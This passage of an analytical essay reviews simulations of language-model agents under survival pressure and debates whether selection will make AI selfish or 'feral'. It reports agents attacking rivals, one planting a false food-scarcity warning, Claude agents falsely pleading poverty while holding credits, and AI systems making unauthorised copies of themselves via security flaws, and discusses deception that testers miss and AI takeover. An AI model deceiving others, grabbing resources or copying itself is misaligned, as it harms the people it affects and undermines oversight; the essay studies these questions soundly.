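| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83.3% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of trials, but it was probably six per cell, because every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth. Under the game prompt, GPT-4.1 mini gave away energy an average of 2.83 times per trial, with a standard deviation of 6.94. One trial with 17 gifts and five trials with none would produce those figures.

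GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six trials (83.3 per cent), and the rate fell to one in six with the game sentence. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Five of the eight models never attacked under the default prompt, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. Neither GPT-4.1 nor Claude Sonnet 4 attacked, while the smaller Gemini model attacked half the time, which does not fit the paper's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive.

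The poison results are stronger when all the models are pooled. With six trials per cell, agents obeyed in 45 of 48 trials on the safe path and in 31 of 48 when they had to cross poison, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But refusing to cross does not prove that an agent values its life. An agent that cared only about the treasure might also have refused, because the prompt warned that an agent stepping on poison would "die soon", and a dead agent can't collect treasure. The three models that always obeyed moved about 6.7 steps north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so the poison may well have killed them before they arrived. Telling agents that they would live just long enough to collect the treasure would help separate a desire to survive from a desire for the treasure.

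### What the comparison between models shows

Masumori and Ikegami attribute these behaviours to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict human-written text. Their design supports at least part of this. All eight models faced the same grid and prompt, but attack rates ranged from zero to 83.3 per cent, so the differences probably came from how the companies had built and trained the models. The effect of the game sentence, if real, came from the prompt, because GPT-4o's weights were the same in both versions.

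After pre-training, companies train their models further to act as helpful assistants, and this could also account for Claude's sharing or GPT-4o's attacks. Running the same trial on one model before and after this later stage would help separate its effects from those of pre-training.

The study could not have shown an effect of selection. The starvation and poison tests each used a single generation. In a separate test of reproduction, GPT-4o mini agents multiplied exponentially for 200 steps and few died. Most reproduced as soon as they had about 150 units of energy, while some saved much more first, which the paper describes as diverse reproductive strategies. Lewontin's principles also require offspring to resemble their parents, and the paper reports no check of whether parents that saved more had offspring that saved more. All the agents had the same model and system prompt, so the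 variation more likely came from their surroundings and the randomness in how a language model picks its words.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their attack rates are a poor guide to current models. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) followed up the idea with a different experiment. They ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, gave each a monthly budget, and treated running out of money as death. The agent software came with default instructions that discouraged self-preservation, and they removed or reversed these instructions.

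One of these agents woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it named itself sami and rewrote the file describing its identity, adding a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". These changes came from the agent revising itself rather than from selection. Masumori and colleagues call the project a proof of concept rather than a controlled experiment. It can't show that a drive to persist arose unprompted, because they had edited the instructions to allow for one.

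### TerraLingua

Selection could in principle have acted in *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world built by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin. Twenty agents start on a 50 × 50 grid with 50 units of energy each. Each agent loses one unit per step, regains energy by eating, and lives for at most 100 steps. An agent with enough energy can produce a child.

All the agents use the same language model, with fixed weights, but each agent's prompt contains eight numbers for personality traits such as honesty, dominance and openness. A child inherits its parent's numbers, and each number has a 50 per cent chance of mutating. One of the eight numbers, fertility, runs from 0.5 ("low reproductive drive") to 1 ("strong reproductive drive"). The designers therefore wrote a reproductive drive into every agent and let evolution change only its strength.

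Agents can also leave artefacts, which are pieces of text that stay on the grid after their authors die. Other agents can read, edit, carry or destroy them. A separate set of language models, called the AI Anthropologist, analyses each run afterwards without influencing the world. It reads the logs, labels what the agents did, and identifies which artefacts drew on earlier ones.

The researchers tried eight versions of the world, with five runs of up to 3,000 steps each. Six of them compare as follows:

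| Version | What differs | Average length of run (steps) | Artefacts per agent | Longest chain of artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | Agents can't see artefacts after making them | 2,251 | 3.3 | 51 |
| Core | Standard version | 1,671 | 5.3 | 175 |
| No motivation | No paragraph about goals | 1,590 | 2.3 | 152 |
| Long memory | Agents see their last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 | 200 |
| Abundance | Plenty of food, and long memory | 419 | 3.7 | 102 |
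| Creative | Prompt urges agents to create | 108 | 9.6 | – |

The last paragraph of the standard prompt tells agents that they have no set goal and may choose their own, with "survive" among the examples. Deleting that paragraph shortened the average run by only 5 per cent, so the agents did not need the suggestion to keep themselves fed. The rest of the prompt still called each agent "an autonomous living being" and explained how it could die.

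Replacing the paragraph with one about creativity made agents write constantly, neglect food and rarely reproduce. Their populations lasted 108 steps on average, barely longer than one agent's maximum lifespan. A few sentences were enough to override whatever the model had learned in training about staying alive.

#### Selection on agents

The standard runs lasted long enough for at least sixteen generations, and they appear to meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. If fertile agents had more children, average fertility should have risen. But *TerraLingua* compares only how long populations lasted and what they wrote. It doesn't report how the inherited traits changed, and it includes no neutral control.

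The table omits two versions. One deducted energy from agents for each artefact. The other removed the personality numbers, so selection had no inherited differences to act on. Without selection on their traits, agents still wrote texts as complex as those in the standard version, with an average score of 0.68 in both on a scale that combined measures such as rare vocabulary and sentence structure. However, fewer artefacts became hubs that drew on many others and inspired many more, so personality may have mattered for that.

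Some behaviour was also present from the start. At step 0 of one run, before any agent had died or reproduced, an agent left a note that read "Hello, I'm alive!" The researchers think conflict was generally scarce because later training had made the model cooperative, a trait the founders also brought with them.

#### Selection on artefacts

The evidence for inheritance among artefacts is better. When agents could see existing artefacts, the longest chain of artefacts building on one another averaged 175 links, against 51 when they couldn't, even though the runs without visible artefacts lasted longer. Agents that can't see artefacts can still remember or talk about them, which would produce some real links. But the measured chains may also include false links, since the AI Anthropologist could infer descent between texts that are alike only because the same model wrote them.

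Hiding the artefacts removes heredity, so the comparison shows that agents build on what they read, but not that better artefacts leave more descendants. An artefact might spread because it helps its readers find food, because it lies where many agents pass, or because the model tends to elaborate on that sort of text. A neutral control would show each agent as many artefacts as it would otherwise have seen, but chosen at random. If chains still grew as long and artefacts as complex, selection among artefacts would not be needed to explain either.

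Artefacts can carry survival drives. Agents in *TerraLingua* wrote survival guides that later agents extended, and one artefact read "I will not be forgotten". One agent put up a false warning that food was scarce in the south, and wrote in its private reasoning that it hoped to keep others away. The agent stated a sub-goal and acted on it, but a single case can't show whether the trick spread because it worked.

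### Five towns without births

The company Emergence AI ran a more widely reported experiment, which Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, describe in detail. Five simulated towns each had ten agents with the same roles and the same rules, and ran for 15 days. Four towns used one language model each, and the fifth used a mixture. The company's own summary, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, gives the crime counts below, which cover one representative run per town:

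| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |

(Akkil and colleagues count only 237 crimes in the mixed town.)

No town produced a new agent. Residents could create one by a 70 per cent vote, and the mixed town approved a newcomer called Lux, but Lux never appeared. Deaths changed which agents were left in a town, but the survivors had no offspring to inherit their traits.

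Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (September 2026) reported the researchers' view that the agents committed crimes because they had ample time to "evolve" distinct personalities. The agents did not evolve in the biological sense, since their weights stayed fixed while their memories, diaries and records of relationships grew. Having ample time to develop personalities also can't explain the behavior in the Grok town, where fighting broke out within hours and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

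The prompts explain more of the agents' survival drives than selection does. Each agent's prompt contained the warning "YOU WILL DIE" if its energy reached zero, and its stated ultimate goal included "live, explore, thrive". Agents needed credits to recharge their energy, which they could earn, ask for or steal. The prompts described violence as criminal, but they also listed punching and intimidation as ways to gain influence, one of the agents' four needs. The "conflict mediator" had instructions to manufacture conflict, and the intelligence specialist had instructions to "take what you can".

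Yet agents with these instructions behaved very differently depending on the model. The GPT-5-mini agents all died within seven days because they didn't do what was needed to survive. Emergence AI also reports that an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Giving agents the goal of living therefore didn't guarantee that they could survive, or that they would consistently prefer to.

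The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' pleas for help against the record of credits and found 18 in which a Claude agent claimed to have nothing left while it still held credits. Several were the same claim sent to different neighbours, so there were fewer than 18 separate incidents. These agents used the threat of their own death to get resources, which might well be called a survival strategy but could equally be a way of collecting credits for other projects.

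Agents also behaved differently with different neighbours. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Claude agents committed no violations in their own town and three in the mixed one, all by one agent, which threatened and robbed a neighbour that had twice burned down the agent's home. Each model was the same in both towns, so its weights alone don't determine how it behaves. But the comparison is uneven because each model filled only two or three of the ten roles in the mixed town. The company makes no causal claims about the models.

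### Text that must be rewritten to last

In the towns, agents died but did not reproduce. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, studied a world where agents neither die nor reproduce, but their writing decays. Three agents share a text store and send each other messages, but remember nothing between turns. Their instructions are to be curious and creative, to "explore and play", and to continue their work.

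After each cycle, the program corrupts some of the letters and digits in the store. Text is fairly safe for about three cycles, then decays faster and faster until the program deletes it at around 16 cycles. Content lasts longer than that only if an agent reads it and writes it out again.

In ten runs of 100 cycles, some invented names stayed in use for almost the whole run. The model might have come up with the same names anyway, so Jones and Hauert excluded any term that appeared in more than one run. They also required each term to recur without long gaps. The terms that met both conditions were probably passed on through the store.

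They describe the decay as evolutionary pressure, but they also argue that the agents reconstruct ideas rather than copy them, and that each new version shifts towards what the model tends to write. Gurkan and colleagues measured this mutation bias, which could make a theme persist without any competition between themes.

In some runs, the agents kept their text unusually fresh by writing a new entry every cycle, named after the cycle's number. Jones and Hauert think the agents adopted this naming system because their prompt included the number. The agents may therefore have been following a cue that happened to protect their writing, rather than trying to preserve their culture. A run with no decay, which Jones and Hauert name as their immediate next experiment, would show whether the agents do the same when nothing threatens their text.

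### Separating training from selection

The simplest control is to give founders and their descendants the same test. Suppose 60 per cent of founders refuse to cross the poison, and 90 per cent of their descendants refuse after twenty generations. A neutral control, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues ran in their arithmetic markets, would then show how much of the rise is due to selection. If 85 per cent of the descendants in the neutral runs also refuse, selection explains about 5 of the 30 extra percentage points, and most of the rest comes from how the model rewrites prompts.

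A researcher could also swap prompts between models. If a late-generation prompt makes a different model avoid danger more than a founder's prompt does, the inherited text carries at least part of the tendency. If that model behaves the same with either prompt, the tendency probably depended on the original model.

Researchers could also test this by selecting in the opposite direction. Muszyński and colleagues bred Pong players that lost, and a researcher could copy the agents that die soonest. A drive that depends on selection should then weaken over the generations. If agents keep hoarding energy and avoiding danger even though this leaves them fewer descendants, something other than selection is maintaining the behaviour, and the model's training is the obvious candidate.

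Researchers could test how much the wording matters by changing it while keeping the rules the same. For example, they could call energy "points" and tell agents that they leave the grid at zero. Masumori and Ikegami tried a small version of this by removing the word "kill" from the attack instruction, and the agents behaved much the same. But their prompt still described running out of energy as death, the word most likely to activate what a model learned about staying alive from its training text.

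The *TerraLingua* data and code are public, so it may be possible to check for selection without running a new simulation. The founders' fertility values are drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1, so they average about 0.75. If the average rises towards 1 in the birth records of the standard runs, selection may have strengthened the reproductive drive that the designers wrote in. Rerunning the world with randomly chosen parents would show whether mutation alone could produce the same rise.

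## What do these results imply about the goals of trained and deployed AI?

The language-model agents in these worlds seem to get most of their apparent drives from training and prompts, and the same is probably true of the AI systems that people use. Two arguments about those systems draw on evolution. According to the human-evolution analogy, training may not make an AI aim at its training objective, just as natural selection did not make humans aim at fitness. According to the competition argument, AI systems will themselves come under selection, which will favour selfish ones. These arguments need different evidence, because a single AI with no rivals could acquire an unintended goal in training, and a population of AIs that all began with good goals could still change for the worse under selection.

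### The analogy with human evolution

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both expect advanced AI to end in disaster by default, are the best-known defenders of the analogy. Its steps are roughly these:

- Natural selection shaped human minds by favouring whatever raised inclusive fitness.
- Humans don't aim at inclusive fitness. They value food, sex, art, friendship and children for themselves.
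- Training resembles natural selection, because it keeps whatever scores well without installing the score itself as a goal.
- So an AI trained on some objective may aim at something else, and nobody may notice until the AI is capable enough to find options that never came up in training.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, an essay by Jacob Cannell that disputes the analogy between evolution and AI training, quotes Soares's summary of it. Our ancestors could not reason about inclusive fitness, so they ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Their descendants can reason about it but haven't switched to pursuing it. "Instead, they invent condoms," Soares writes. He expects something similar in AI, where a system's abilities leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to carry over. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

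Soares uses thought experiments to argue that even wanting children differs from wanting genetic fitness, although fitness depends mostly on having children. Most parents would still love a child who somehow moved into a body without genes, even though the parents' genetic legacy would be gone. And hardly anyone would agree to die so that something else could use their atoms to spread their genes as efficiently as possible. Like the drained lake example, these cases separate two outcomes that usually occur together.

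The weak form of the conclusion is that an AI's goals may differ from its training objective by some unknown amount. The strong form is that they will differ enough to cause a catastrophe unless someone prevents it. Kaj Sotala, a critic of the analogy, accepts the weak form but thinks human evolution doesn't support the strong one.

#### Did evolution have a target?

Sotala objects that fitness measures how strongly selection acts on a trait, and is not a constant goal of selection. Selection may favour bacteria that produce a toxin and its antidote, and later favour bacteria that produce neither. If selection keeps reversing like this, the oddities of modern human behaviour might show only that evolution never optimised for any single thing.

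One reply is that training can have a shifting target too. A Go program that learns by playing other learning programs may learn a tactic that beats weak opponents but stops working once they learn to block it. Sotala answers that the program is still rewarded for winning throughout. But in evolution, "surviving and reproducing" also stays the same while the ways of doing it change, so this answer alone doesn't distinguish training from evolution.

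A better distinction is that the hide-and-seek agents learned directly from their reward, while no animal receives its fitness as a signal. The reward rule stayed fixed while the tactics it favoured kept changing. This difference favours Sotala's view, because it gives a trained network a chance that animals lacked to learn its objective.

However, an agent's values can differ from fitness even when the fitness measure stays fixed. In the worm-hunting task that Singh and colleagues studied, fitness was always the number of worms eaten, yet the best reward function put most of its weight on doing something new.

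The exchange with Sotala also produced a version of the analogy that doesn't require a fixed target. Some human drives, such as curiosity and the fear of death, specify almost nothing about how to satisfy them. People with these ancient drives eventually did things that no ancestor had done, such as eradicating smallpox. An AI with equally abstract drives might act in unfamiliar ways once its knowledge or options changed. Sotala agrees that this can happen, but points out that people in the distant past also hated disease and would have welcomed the eradication of smallpox. If an AI's values carried over to new situations that well, its makers might be quite happy with the result.

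### Two loops or one

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that evolution and AI training work differently. Evolution adjusts genes, the genes build a brain, and the brain then learns for a lifetime. Pope estimates that a human brain takes about 1.2 billion learning steps for each step of evolution, assuming two updates a second and 20-year generations. In most species, all that learning is lost when the animal dies.

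Culture let people pass on some of what they learned in their lifetimes. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning reached the next generation, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. He thinks this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly. AI training has no similar untapped source of rapid progress, because developers already use most of their computation to train one large network, and relatively little on an outer search over ways of learning.

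To repeat the human case, developers would have to do three strange things at once: build an inner learner whose objective did not include human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Pope still allows that AI could improve very quickly by other routes, such as AI systems contributing to AI research, but he expects these routes to give developers more chances to experiment along the way.

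Much of this concerns sudden jumps in ability, which is only half of what Soares claims, but the difference in mechanism between selection and training also matters for goals. The evolved-reward experiments (Singh and colleagues' tasks, capture the flag, and Kanagawa and Doya's prey and predators) all had two loops, with a learner inside a search or selection process that set its rewards. They support the premise that selecting for one outcome can produce agents that value another. But they can't show that training resembles selection in this respect, because in ordinary training the algorithm changes the network's weights directly, with no inherited reward function between the score and the network.

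Some evolved agents have only one loop. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a simulated bacterium whose controllers each run its body for a limited time, which runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When a controller's time runs out, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over the same body. No controller can sense its remaining time, and none receives a reward.

In one of Shkolnikov's worlds, a separate guidance signal already brought the body close to the food. Selection favoured a nearly constant backward push, which happened to hold the body just inside the feeding area and was easier to evolve than the sensor-based steering he had expected. A hand-built controller that used the sensors did better. In another world, where the guidance signal was out of date, controllers did evolve to use their sensors, and the share of time spent near food rose from about 3 per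 cent to between 68 and 86 per cent.

Shkolnikov then swapped the left and right food sensors. A controller that could no longer evolve kept its old mapping and steered away from the food, while a population that was still evolving acquired a new one. So a single loop can also produce a controller that serves a criterion it doesn't represent. But these sensing controllers had only twenty adjustable numbers and could hardly have represented such an abstract criterion. A large language model could represent its training objective, but that doesn't settle whether it adopts that objective as a goal.

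Researchers can study whether trained AI will have unintended goals without relying on the analogy to human evolution. They can train a network on a score, then change its environment so that pursuing some likely substitute no longer raises the score, and see which of the two the network pursues. Pope's objection weakens human evolution as evidence that trained AI will have unintended goals, but trained AI could still have them.

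### Are eight billion humans a success?

Cannell accepts the comparison but draws the opposite lesson. If evolution's objective is roughly the number of copies of human genes, Cannell argues, then humans are an enormous success, scoring more than 10,000 times higher than a typical species of great ape. Few people consciously pursue fitness, but their drives together still produced this result. Archaeologists also haven't found the ruins of intelligent species that died out, as we might expect if intelligence usually led a species away from reproducing.

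Critics replied in the essay's comments that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large totals. Suppose gene A makes its carriers breed slightly more, but each copy makes the whole species breed slightly less. Gene B does the reverse. Like the defectors in the prisoner's dilemma, gene A spreads to everyone, even if the species then dies out, and gene B disappears.

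Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and species, and that humans do well on any reasonable measure. The critics are right about what selection among individuals favours. They also point out that anyone can make any search look successful by picking an extreme result and then declaring it the target. But a narrower version of Cannell's observation holds, which is that a species can have motives that differ from fitness and still multiply for a very long time.

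How long is harder to say. Cannell notes that people have had some form of contraception for at least 5,000 years. One critic observed that people with the most control over family size now tend to choose smaller families, as Soares's argument would predict. Selection may eventually favour people who want more children, but that correction would take many generations, and an AI developer might not have that long.

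The comparison also depends on power being spread out, and Cannell has conceded that it breaks down if a single AI takes over early. Across a whole species, individuals' peculiar wishes average out, but one medieval person with overwhelming magic might not have used it to multiply human genes.

### The competition argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, is concerned with populations of AIs. He contrasts this with the more familiar worry about unreliable training, in which the only AI that matters sits in a leading laboratory's server room. In his picture, many AIs act in the world at once, and the dangerous ones resemble an invasive species. The argument has four steps:

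- AI systems vary, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones. These are Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection will act on AI.
- Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or partners who can return a favour, and these are unlikely to protect humans from much more capable AIs.
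- Competition will push companies and governments to hand over more decisions to whichever agents are most effective.
- So the AIs that spread will tend to be selfish, and humans will lose control to them.

Hendrycks doesn't expect every AI to seek unlimited power, because pursuing any aim to an extreme can lower fitness. He thinks that once Lewontin's conditions are met, the risk is a question of degree.

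In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection among AIs does not by itself imply selfishness. They call an AI selfish to the extent that it values its own continued existence, and perhaps its reproduction, unconditionally and regardless of what its designers want. In their view, Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection to show that it will occur, then concludes that AIs will be selfish, which follows only if selection is blind.

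#### Dogs and airliners

Their counterexample is the dog. Dogs vary, inherit their temperament and reproduce at different rates, so they meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. But people have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient. On this view, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Humans decide which AI systems to develop, release and retire, so AI counts as domesticated. It would "go feral" if it began to copy itself without human supervision.

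Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Boudry and Friederich point to dogs bred to fight, and to armies that might breed AI systems to kill. They argue that markets can reward safety when customers, regulators and courts punish failure. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am.

They consider two reasons why AI might be harder to control than aircraft. AI has many more uses, so regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, and engineers don't fully understand how trained networks work. They reply that breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics, although they occasionally produced poisonous crops.

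A more serious problem for domestication is that an AI might understand what its selectors want and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection seems circular, because an AI must already be selfish to have selfish aims to hide. This answers the worry about scheming, but even without scheming, a breeder who relies on an imperfect test selects for whatever passes it. The Avida organisms that adapted to a test of their replication rate, for example, had no aims to conceal.

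### The 2026 exchange

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry renewed the warning in *Evolvable AI* in April 2026. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They fear that AI development is drifting from the first towards the second, and that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under absolute, centralised human control.

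In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their objections to the domestication reply and answers each one. He published a shorter version as a commentary in the same journal as their paper.

Müller and colleagues' main objection is that developers select AI for cognitive ability, and human control of animals depends on humans having more of that ability. Farmers breed animals for milk or fur, which doesn't affect whether the farmer stays in charge. Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer, which has surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program only chooses moves on a board, so playing better doesn't help it affect its own supervision. An agent that writes code and uses other people's computers may be able to affect how it is supervised.

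They also object that nobody controls the whole process. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Even if a company selects for docility, a platform may later select for engagement or for evading filters, and attackers may select for offensive ability. Boudry replies that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders, whose differing tastes produced many breeds and no single selfish type. An AI bred for addiction or crime can do harm, but in his view that harm comes from human intentions, as it does with cigarettes.

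Their disagreement about the *Darwin Gödel Machine* shows how much depends on who or what selects the agents. The system's coding agents produce modified versions of themselves, and the more successful versions get to produce more. Müller and colleagues see the system as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that humans chose the two sets of coding problems that largely determine success, so humans are still the breeders. He is right, judging by who sets the score. The same system could behave quite differently if its agents had to earn the money for their own computation.

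Both sides also mention that AI lineages can share innovations, but they draw opposite conclusions. Boudry and Friederich argue that borrowing between lineages mixes their lines of descent, which weakens natural selection. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares borrowing to bacteria picking up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria instead of waiting for the right mutation. An AI might similarly find and add the code it needed to survive. Borrowing can plausibly both make descent harder to trace and spread a useful trait faster than inheritance from parent to child.

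#### Copies without evolution

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests without anyone explicitly asking them to. Some have made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws in other machines. They accept that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". The copying does show that an ability needed for an ecosystem scenario can appear before any evolutionary selection has taken place.

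They also argue that humans can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, and that behavioural tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Because the stakes are so high, they call for regulation before the danger is certain. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that precaution has downsides too, citing opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

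His deeper disagreement is about goals. He argues that evolved creatures have lasting drives tied to their own survival, while the "goals" of AI systems are narrow targets that depend on context. In his view, a language model would sit idle forever if left alone, and one that appears to deceive has no stake in the result because its future propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives.

That last claim is truer of a model than of the systems people build around it. Shkolnikov notes that schedulers already start agents at set times, without anyone prompting them. People still set the agents' objectives, but the agents don't need an evolved drive to keep acting.

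Boudry's claim about propagation also fits poorly with his earlier essay, in which he argued that deception lowers an AI's fitness because companies retrain models that deceive. If so, the spread of a deceptive tendency does depend on whether anyone detects it. Retraining then favours both honest models and models whose deception testers miss, and how many of each it produces depends on the quality of the tests.

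*Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), another of Boudry's essays, mentions a rival explanation for self-preservation that doesn't involve selection. Staying in operation is a useful sub-goal for almost any task, or as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry finds this argument speculative. If it is sound, though, domesticating AI would not remove the problem, because an obedient agent could resist interruption to finish its work.

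Evolution can also cause harm without selfishness. The philosophers Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao discuss this point in their 2026 paper *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. An example of such harm is the token market that Pilgrim and colleagues ran, where answers became cheaper and worse.

#### If some AI does go feral

Boudry thinks feral AI will probably appear at some point, through accident or malice. He agrees with Müller and colleagues that it would be hard to eradicate, since any imperfect attempt would favour the copies best at escaping, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI helping the defenders, and he notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

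Surviving pairs of hosts and parasites offer limited reassurance because they are a biased sample: hosts that parasites wiped out are no longer around to study. In research on evolution to extinction, populations destroyed themselves in models and sometimes in the laboratory, because selection favors traits that help individuals reproduce now, even if those traits later destroy the population. Boudry's comparison with computer viruses is closer to the case of AI, but most computer viruses don't mutate and none can plan.

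### Who selects deployed agents?

Whether deployed AI meets Lewontin's conditions depends on what is being copied:

| What gets copied | Source of variation | Heredity | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's line of models | New designs, data and training methods | Partial, as each large model usually starts training afresh | Developers, then customers |
| Models with public weights | Retraining and editing by users | Strong, as weights copy exactly | Users, platforms, attackers |
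| Prompts and agent templates | Rewriting by people or models | Strong for exact text, less certain for behaviour after rewriting | Operators who keep what works |
| Agents that copy themselves | Little, if copies are exact | Strong | Nobody, if humans lose control of the copying |

Variation and unequal success are easy to find in the first three rows. Heredity is the condition that most needs to be measured. Chong and colleagues found that a rewritten prompt can pass on much less of an agent's behaviour than intended, so a successful template may have thousands of rewritten descendants that resemble it more in wording than in behaviour.

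Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurements of this kind. They find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but argue that regulators can't act on it without a reproducible way to tell when a deployment has become evolvable. They propose assessing the whole system around a model as well as the model.

Humans do the selecting in the first three rows, which supports the domestication reply, but most of them aren't breeding AI on purpose. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for cases in which people keep the animals they like without planning to change the breed, and he placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. An operator who drops the more expensive of two agents does much the same thing. In the token market, a buyer who looked only at the bill would have selected for wrong answers without wanting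 them.

### What a population of twenty can tell us

The size of the simulated populations hardly matters for the human-evolution analogy. Simulating a million of Kanagawa and Doya's prey would give better estimates of which values evolve, but the prey would still be learners with inherited rewards, and the disputed premise is about networks trained without inherited rewards.

Simulations test the competition argument more directly, because they contain the process it describes. The markets run by Pilgrim and colleagues show that selection can push language-model agents in a direction that none of them chose, but they don't show how often this would happen elsewhere. The researchers describe their market rules as simple but not realistic.

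These experiments could understate or overstate how strongly selection would act on deployed agents. Among twenty agents, many lineages die out by chance, so a slight advantage often makes no difference. The same advantage could decide the outcome among a million agents, so small experiments may miss weak pressures that would matter in a real market. On the other hand, the selection pressure in the token market was extreme, and real companies can change the rules when they dislike the results.

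Pilgrim and colleagues expect some pressure towards brevity in practice, because most real systems charge for tokens or limit them. They also name other traits that may be linked. Training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave much more broadly, and training it for human approval can make it more flattering and less accurate. Selection for one linked trait could also spread the other, though agents that perform poorly should do worse wherever customers check their work.

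Their figures roughly indicate how much checking that might take. Suppose a market charges 1 unit per token and fines an agent 500 units for each wrong answer that a buyer catches. A careful agent like those in the final accuracy market uses 443 tokens and is wrong 6 per cent of the time, while a terse one like those in the final token market uses 160 tokens and is wrong 90 per cent of the time. The careful agent pays 283 units more for tokens but, if buyers check a share *q* of the answers, saves 500 × (0.90 − 0.06) × *q* = 420*q* units in fines. It pays less overall only if buyers check more than about 67 per cent of the answers.

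Both agents would lose money unless the payment per answer rose well above 100 units. A higher payment would help them equally, so it would not change the threshold. Larger fines would lower the threshold, as would a prompt that got correct answers in fewer tokens. An experiment that varied the amount of checking would show how attentive the breeders have to be, so it would test the domestication reply more directly than the existing markets do.
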